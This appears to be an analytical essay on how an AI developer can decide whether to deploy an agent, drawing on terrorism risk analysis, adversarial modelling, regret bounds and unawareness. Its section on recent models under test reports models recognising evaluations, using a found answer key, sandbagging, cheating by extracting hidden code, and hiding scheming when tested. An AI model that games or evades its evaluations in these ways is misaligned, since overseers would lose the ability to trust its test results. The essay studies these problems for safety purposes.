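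In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of a terrorist attack. It used an event tree, a tool engineers use for reactors, and experts supplied a probability for each of the terrorists' choices, such as the target and the pathogen. The department asked the National Research Council to review the work. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes and more basic problems with how the assessment represented terrorists. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), who served on the review committee, explain in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the experts had treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or equipment failures. They argue that an analyst using the same method before September 2001 would have multiplied a small probability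 of choosing the World Trade Center by a small probability of using planes, and dismissed the result as insignificant.

That example is a little unfair, because one plan can have a low probability even when the total for all plans is high. The stronger objection is that the probabilities change when the defender acts on them. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who reads the ranking avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which look too hard. He picks the middle one, so the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen. If he chose whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed, any ranking, even a random one, would come true.

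Keeping the assessment secret doesn't remove the problem, because the attacker may know other things that the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two kinds of attack:

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 succeed (50%) | 10 of 11 succeed (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 succeed (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeed (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 succeed (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeed (11%) |

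A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against attack A. But attack B works about twice as often for either kind of attacker, and looks harmless only because elite attackers have seldom tried it. If the new defences push attackers towards attack B, the attackers will succeed more often than before. An incident log could mislead an AI developer in the same way, because it records where agents have misbehaved so far, which may be a poor guide to where they could misbehave most successfully.

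Defenders of the official method replied that every probability depends on what the assessor knows, whether the subject is a terrorist or a storm. That is true, and a Bayesian can take an opponent's reactions into account. Brown and Cox accept that an assessor can model what an attacker might learn, but they object that experts who write down a probability for each attack usually skip this step.

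### Modelling the opponent's choice

The council's committee wanted methods for working out which acts would best serve the terrorists' aims, so that experts wouldn't have to guess how likely each act is. Cox likewise recommended predicting the attacker's best response to each defence and choosing a defence on that basis. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) developed a Bayesian version of this idea in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*.

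In adversarial risk analysis, the defender writes down what she believes about the attacker's goals, resources and expectations, with a probability distribution for everything she is unsure of. A computer draws one set of values from these distributions and finds the attacker's best action given those values. It repeats this many times. If attacking the port is best in 300 draws out of 1,000, she gives that attack a probability of 30%. She then picks the defence with the highest expected value. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020), this method avoids the usual assumption in game theory that each side knows what the other believes. It also avoids preparing for the most damaging attack possible when the real opponent may be less ruthless.

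The opponent may also be modelling the defender. Banks and colleagues describe two people, Daphne and Apollo, who submit sealed bids for a rare book. A "level-0" bidder doesn't think about the other person. A level-1 bidder assumes the other is at level 0, and a level-2 bidder assumes the other is at level 1. Apollo is at level 1, and given his beliefs about how Daphne bids, his best offer is 90% of what the book is worth to him. Daphne, at level 2, works this out and sets her bid accordingly. Experiments suggest that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

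Against a more capable opponent, the method needs assumptions that are hard to defend. The modeller has to list the opponent's options and calculate which is best for it, although the opponent is better at finding good options. She also has to reason more deeply than the opponent. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) describes her as trying to think one level deeper, while *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) notes that her computing power or mental capacity limits how many levels she can manage. Where she lacks information, Banks and colleagues suggest a "non-informative" distribution, which brings back the problems of the principle of indifference.

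The method is more useful for the narrow question of whether an agent would behave well in a trial. An assessor doesn't need superhuman ability to see that a disastrous agent would gain by passing if failure meant being switched off. Suppose that in 70% of the developer's draws, a disastrous agent recognises the trial and prefers to wait for release, so it passes. In the other 30%, it passes one time in ten. Then q is 73%, a pass lowers p only to 9.1%, and staging remains best. A pass would justify deploying only if the agent recognised the trial and waited in fewer than about 24% of the draws.

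The 70% is a judgement, but people can investigate it by studying how well agents recognise trials and whether they behave differently when they do. This is easier than predicting everything a superhuman agent might try.

### A guarantee that needs no forecast

Some methods need no model of the opponent. Hedge, an algorithm that the computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in the 1990s, chooses repeatedly among N options and makes no assumption about where the losses come from. Every option starts with a weight of 1. In each round, Hedge picks an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It then takes the loss each option would have incurred, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies that option's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number. An option that keeps losing is soon unlikely to be picked.

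After T rounds, Hedge's expected total loss exceeds that of the best single option by at most

ln N / η + ηT / 8.

The proof tracks the sum of the weights. The sum shrinks as Hedge loses, but it can't fall below the weight of the best option, so Hedge can't lose much more than that option does. The first term is the cost of starting with no idea which option is best, and the second is the cost of reacting to each round's losses. Choosing η to make the two equal gives a bound of

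√((T/2) ln N).

With 10 options, 10,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, the Hedge algorithm's expected total loss exceeds that of the best single option by at most about 107, or roughly 0.011 per round. This bound holds even if an opponent who knows the algorithm sets the losses, as long as the opponent can't predict the random picks. A developer could use Hedge to choose which of ten monitoring programs to rely on for each of 10,000 routine tasks, even if it suspected an agent of trying to fool them.

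Deciding whether to release a superhuman agent is a much worse fit. For a single choice among the developer's three acts, the bound on the shortfall is 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 815 in the deployment table, where values run from 100 down to −1000. Over 10,000 releases the average shortfall would be small, but the guarantee would still allow about 80 disasters. The developer would also have to learn after each round what every act would have lost, but a developer that delays doesn't find out what its agent would have done.

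An irreversible loss makes the guarantee useless, as it does for Appel and Kosoy's learners. Suppose that after one disaster, every act loses 1 in every later round. Hedge starts with equal weights, so it has a one in three chance of deploying in the first round. If it deploys and the agent is disastrous, the developer loses 1 in each of the 10,000 rounds. Hedge's regret is still only 1, because the bound compares it with the other acts under the conditions in each round, and after the disaster delay also loses 1 per round. A developer that had delayed from the start might have lost nothing.

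### What recent models do under test

Current models often recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one case Claude Opus 4.6, working through a set of web research questions, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. In another, Anthropic found signs in a model's internal activity that it had recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in a software benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding. Such signs appeared in under 1% of real conversations.

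These percentages lie on either side of 24%, the point at which passing the test would no longer justify deployment. The comparison is only suggestive, because a model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and nothing indicates that these models had disastrous goals. A more capable agent would probably recognise tests more often.

A study that OpenAI published in September 2025 with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Training models not to scheme made covert misbehaviour rarer but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and rarer when they introduced such reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that at least part of the apparent improvement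 depended on the models' awareness of the test. They add that a test with this awareness suppressed still differs from real use in many ways, so the study can't show how often the models would misbehave after release.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a model's remarks about being tested as a warning sign, but cautions that a lack of remarks is not evidence that the model hasn't noticed the test.

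Models can also manipulate tests of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "sandbagging", in which a model does worse in a test than elsewhere. A developer that took such a result at face value would underestimate w, the chance that an agent with conflicting goals prevails. Cheating would lead the developer to overestimate it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to find the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half its attempts. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

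| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of rival models. That was reasonable, but the approach works only while a new model resembles its predecessors.

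METR found the visible misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, since it suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR would be more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The deployment table shows why a cleaner record can be less reassuring. If a company trains its models until they stop failing a trial, a disastrous agent's chance of passing might rise from 10% to 90%. The next pass would leave p at 10.9% instead of 1.3%, although the test report would look the same. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

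### How tests could become informative again

The most direct remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. For GPT-5.2, another copy of the model then sorted transcripts. It labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for the replayed conversations was close to that for real ones.

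The replays also predicted behaviour fairly well. When the rate of a fault rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, they predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the faults for which OpenAI could compare the two methods, replays were right 92% of the time, while prompts chosen to provoke failures were right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and there were 35.2.

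Replaying old conversations with a new model is much better suited to finding common faults than disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Old conversations may also give the new model no opportunity to use abilities that its predecessor lacked. And although GPT-5.2 had difficulty telling replays from real use, a superhuman agent might not.

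Developers can also measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by running the same task with and without signs of a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score across the two settings can't reveal this difference. A model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, below a limit of 10%. If the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. They recommend that developers report this gap and withdraw any claim about real use that it undermines. They would also keep some test material secret and change methods over time, because developers can train models, even unintentionally, to hide the behaviour a known test is designed to detect.

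METR argues that outsiders need deep access to the company's internal systems, not just a chance to question the finished model, to check whether the model has learned to evade monitoring. It also credits OpenAI with not training the model on its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. For the developer in the running example, knowing how the agent came to pass its tests could be more useful than another hundred passes, because the training history bears directly on q.

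Testing whether an agent would cause a catastrophe matters most, but it is the hardest trial to make realistic because nobody can safely give the agent a real opportunity to cause one. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks exist only as tests and so can't be compared with real use. The developer can look for smaller misconduct in ordinary work, where the agent has less reason to suspect a trial. But finding none lowers p only if an agent that would cause a catastrophe would also misbehave in small matters. Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker who waits until success is nearly certain. An agent that patient would pass every trial of this kind, so passing would leave p close to 12%.

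## Outcomes that nobody has listed

A developer that settled on a p of 12% could still choose badly if the deployment table left out a possible outcome. Maximin and minimax regret need a complete list of states, just as expected value does. Leaving out a possible outcome is a problem of unawareness, which a better estimate of p won't solve.

### Missing probabilities and missing outcomes

Drug regulators usually know which harms to look for and lack only the probabilities. If they worry that a new drug damages the liver, they know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, and they need to find out how often a given dose causes it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems needed to count such harms. They argue that people can't yet list the harms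 of the most advanced AI. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), who start from Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "unknown unknowns", observe that economists mostly discuss uncertainties that people can imagine and state. People can't judge the probability of an outcome they have never thought of.

In the philosophical study *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) count a person as aware of a possibility if they could take it into account in the present decision without more evidence or reflection. Early industrialists were unaware of global warming because they had no concept of it, but someone who briefly forgets a familiar danger is also unaware of it. An unlisted outcome can also count in favour of a choice. The people who chose to build Iceland's first hydroelectric plant in 1904 didn't know that burning coal instead would warm the climate, which was one of the best reasons for their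 choice. Similarly, Grossi's unlisted ways to survive would make the true p lower than the estimate.

The developer's table has a column for every agent, since each is either disastrous or not, but its numbers can still leave outcomes out. The developer arrived at a loss of 80 for staging by imagining particular disasters. If the agent could do damage during a limited release in a way that nobody imagined, 80 may be far too low. The developer can deal with this by splitting the "disastrous" column, which Steele and Stefánsson call refinement. Or it can let the two columns stand only for the scenarios it had in mind and add a new one, which they call expansion.

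Unawareness is a bigger problem when the agent is more capable, because a more capable agent is more likely to find options that its assessors have never considered. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI might be more likely to choose harms that people haven't imagined, because people prepare for the harms they do imagine.

### A column for everything else

The simplest remedy is to add a column for "something else", known as a catch-all. Suppose the developer gives it a probability of 10% and divides the remaining 90% between benign and disastrous in the old proportions, 88 to 12. The agent is then benign with a probability of 79.2% and disastrous with a probability of 10.8%. The listed outcomes of staging contribute 0.792 × 60 − 0.108 × 80, or about 38.9. If x is the value of staging in the new column,

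EV(Stage) = 38.9 + 0.1x.

If delay is worth 0 in that column too, staging beats delay only when x is above about −389. The limit depends heavily on the size of the catch-all:

| Probability of the catch-all | Contribution of staging's listed outcomes | Staging beats delay if x is above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 42.8 | −4,277 |
| 5% | 41.0 | −821 |
| 10% | 38.9 | −389 |
| 30% | 30.2 | −101 |

With a 10% catch-all, staging is still better than delay if the unlisted outcome is four times as bad as the staged disaster the developer had imagined, but not if it is as bad as a disaster after wide release. Nobody can calculate x from a description of the outcome, because any outcome someone could describe would have its own column. But the developer needs only the difference between staging and delay, not x itself. If delay would also lose 300 in the new column, staging would be better as long as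 x was above −689.

Decision rules that don't use probabilities do no better. If an unlisted outcome could be arbitrarily bad under every act, maximin can't rank the acts. If delay is worth 0 in the new column and deploying is worth 0 or less, minimax regret selects staging only while x is above −100. That threshold is the same whether the catch-all has a probability of 10% or one in a million.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be, because that would require grasping the complete set of possibilities. They prefer a "subjective" catch-all, which covers only what a person suspects they have left out. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer the plan to doing nothing in every event she can list, and still reject it because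 she fears something she can't list. If her preferences are consistent, an observer can work out roughly how bad she must expect the unlisted outcome to be. Similarly, a developer that would stage on the listed outcomes alone, but delays because of a 10% catch-all, acts as if x were below −389.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest that the policymaker could base this value on the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies, which she might judge to have been mostly harmful disruptions. This might justify a negative x, but the developer could hardly use it to work out whether x is −100 or −1,000, and the decision depends on which it is.

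### What a discovery does to the other probabilities

When somebody thinks of a new possibility, the developer has to make room for it among the old ones. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are two possibilities that can't both be true, P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

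The developer followed this rule when it kept the ratio of benign to disastrous at 88 to 12. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement because a new idea can change how people interpret old evidence. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you hadn't considered. You now find an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although reverse Bayesianism requires the ratio of their probabilities to stay the same.

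The same thing could happen to a developer that had never considered that an agent might recognise tests. Once someone suggests it, the developer might raise its estimate of a disastrous agent's chance of passing the trial from 10% to 90%. In the earlier example, that raises p after a pass from 1.3% to 10.9%. The odds of disaster against a benign outcome become nine times higher without any further testing.

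Defenders can split the change into two steps, first adding the new possibility without changing the old ratios and then updating on what the discovery reveals. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) does this and treats reverse Bayesianism as the special case in which the second step changes nothing. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps for the person to learn from. The developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, since p rises to 10.9% on either account, but it should recognise that a new idea about agents can overturn its estimate as thoroughly as new data can.

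*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that the original theory of reverse Bayesianism did not cover people who expect to become aware of something new. Karni and Vierø extended it to them in 2017. Steele and Stefánsson propose a rule for such people, Awareness Reflection. If the only change will be that you become aware of more possibilities, your credence now should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If the developer thinks another year of brainstorming is equally likely to leave p at 12% or raise it to 30%, it should use 21% today. Otherwise, a bookmaker who knew the developer's expectations could arrange bets on which the developer was certain to lose money.

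This rule could be useful to a developer whose estimates have risen every time someone thought of a new danger. If it expects the pattern to continue, it should raise its estimate now instead of waiting for the next idea. But the rule allows any prediction about later credences, so a developer that expects to worry less in future could lower its estimate by the same reasoning.

### Writing down disasters before they happen

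Carpenter and colleagues want to shrink the catch-all by having people invent disasters systematically. Their model is terrorism insurance. A US government programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material through the centre of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. Nothing like it has happened, but the description is detailed enough for an insurer to work out which customers would make claims.

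The method called "dark speculation" divides catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. In each round, an agency writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe, which moves one event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. It then sends the story to underwriters, the people who price insurance, who estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The agency combines their estimates with data on real events, publishes the result and starts another story. The writers don't set the probabilities, so underwriters can decide that a frightening story is extremely unlikely.

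The loss model comes from insurance as well. If N(t) is the number of catastrophes of one kind up to time t, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses they cause, the total loss is

Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

Catastrophes occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, with an average loss of ξ each, so the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. For observed events, analysts can estimate λ by dividing the number of events by the number of years, and ξ by averaging the losses. For imagined events, the underwriters have to supply both values.

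Suppose observed events cost 10 units a year, and the underwriters expect an imagined one to happen once a century and cost 1,000, which adds another 10 a year. The agency then estimates a yearly loss of 20. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't speculate and so notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk. If π is 20%, the analyst estimates 12. They prove that this analyst underestimates the yearly loss from each imagined kind of event by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ is its expected yearly frequency and ξ its expected cost. The shortfall is 8 in this example. They also prove that the analyst underestimates how widely losses could vary. If the analyst gradually notices more of the imagined risks, speculation helps most in the early rounds.

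These proofs measure the analyst's error against the agency's estimate instead of the true risk, so they establish less than they seem to. If the imagined event really costs 1 a year, far less than the underwriters estimated, the true total is 11, and the analyst's 12 is much closer than the agency's 20. The model allows for mistakes about the size of losses but assumes they average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues also discuss underwriters who are too anxious, and accept that an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to restrict AI needlessly.

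The terrorism programme is also only a partial precedent. Insurers in that programme mainly estimate losses, whereas under dark speculation they would estimate probabilities too, and nobody can check either estimate until the catastrophe happens. The model assumes that writers and underwriters work independently, but they might not stay independent if they read the same stories year after year. It also assumes that one catastrophe doesn't make another more likely, although a newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks. The comparison leaves out the unimagined group, since neither analyst can detect it.

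Publishing the stories is also a problem if the agent can read them. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some private, although this would make it harder for people to share what they learn.

Dark speculation could still help the developer. Suppose writers describe an event that accounts for 4 of the catch-all's 10 percentage points and has a value of −200 under a staged release and 0 under delay. The listed outcomes of staging now contribute 30.9 instead of 38.9. But only 6% remains in the catch-all, so staging beats delay if x is above about −515, whereas before x had to be above −389. The decision now depends less on outcomes the developer can't describe. The developer may also find a safeguard against the newly described event, which Carpenter and colleagues consider one of the most important benefits.

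This calculation assumes that every discovery makes the catch-all smaller. But a sensible developer might enlarge the catch-all after finding an obvious danger that everyone had missed, because the list now seems less complete than the developer had thought.

### Consequences in the distant future

Scenario writers can help with what an agent might do in its first few years, but much less with consequences centuries away. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people who care equally about all consequences, however distant, have no usable expected value for their actions. Most of what matters to them lies in futures they can't conceive of, and their intuitions can't account for those futures precisely enough to compare plans. He proposes an "unawareness-inclusive expected value", which is a range instead of a single number.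 He concludes that comparing these ranges doesn't show one plan to be better than another, so impartial altruists should suspend judgement. This goes further than the earlier arguments about cluelessness, which can arise even when people have listed every outcome.

For example, suppose that in the deployment table's 10% catch-all, the long-run effects of staging could be anywhere from 10,000 worse than those of delay to 10,000 better. The difference in expected value between staging and delay could then be anywhere from about −961 to 1,039. The listed outcomes contribute only 38.9 to that difference, so they hardly matter, and listing more near-term dangers would not change that.

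A Bayesian could use the principle of indifference to argue that good and bad surprises should cancel out, so that the decision rests on the 38.9. But that principle requires a way to count unimagined futures, and nobody has a natural one. A more promising reply is that someone without a precise expected value can still have a best guess worth acting on. DiGiovanni therefore needs a separate argument against best guesses, and he offers one based on how coarse our understanding is. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that he can't say where understanding becomes too coarse to trust. DiGiovanni recognises some version of this problem, but holds that the line must come somewhere before "promoting the impartial good". Even if the boundary is unclear, some cases can clearly fall beyond it, and the total value of the distant future seems to be one of them.

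Another reply questions the standard itself. In *Cluelessness*, a later summary, DiGiovanni argues that we can justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds only if we expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to weigh all the consequences, would rate it higher. Critics can deny that impartiality requires this. For example, someone could be impartial between people while considering only the effects they have some ability to foresee. This narrower standard seems reasonable for a developer, whose first duty is to the people its agent might harm soon. But anyone who defends staging or delay by its benefits to all future generations still has to answer DiGiovanni's argument.

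### Estimating how much is missing

For some lists, statisticians can estimate how much is missing without knowing what it is. Alan Turing devised a method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of observations).

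If the developer has recorded 200 incidents with its agent, and 12 of them are the only examples of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. When each incident is compared with the other 199, only those 12 have no match, so each of them would have been of a new kind if it had come last.

The method works only if future incidents come from the same mixture of kinds as past ones. A biologist who has netted fish in one lake can estimate how many of its fish belong to species she hasn't caught, but her estimate doesn't apply to a different lake. A more capable agent is more like a different lake, because it can do things that its predecessor couldn't. The estimate would be even less reliable for an agent that avoided every kind of misconduct in the developer's records, because its next incident would always be of a new kind, whatever figure the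 formula gave.

The estimate also depends on how people sort the incidents, and can range from 100% if they treat every incident as unique to zero if they file them all under "unauthorised action". It also doesn't measure how harmful a new kind of incident would be. The developer therefore can't use 6% as the probability of its catch-all, though it could use the method to judge whether it has tested a particular model for long enough.

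To find out whether its lists are improving, the developer would need a record covering several generations of agents. Before each new agent goes into use, assessors would list the incidents they think possible, with a probability for each and for the catch-all, and give the list to an outside body so that nobody could alter it. People who hadn't written the list would later decide whether each real incident was on it. Each entry would have to be specific enough to suggest a safeguard, because "something goes wrong" would cover any incident. The break-ins by Anthropic's models would count as listed only if someone had written beforehand that a configuration mistake might connect a test to the internet. Carpenter and colleagues would publish each story and its estimates, which could provide part of such a record.

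Suppose assessors listed the possible incidents for each new generation of agents before seeing it in use, and missed 30% of the incidents that occurred with one generation, 20% with the next and 10% with the one after. That would be good evidence that they were learning to anticipate more capable agents, provided the worst incidents were not the ones they kept missing. A fall from 30% to 10% during the use of a single agent would show only that they had got to know that agent. If the share stayed at 30% while the assessors kept assigning 10% to the catch-all for unlisted outcomes, they should raise that figure. The record would leave out any incident that an agent had hidden, so outsiders would have to look for incidents themselves instead of relying on the developer's reports.
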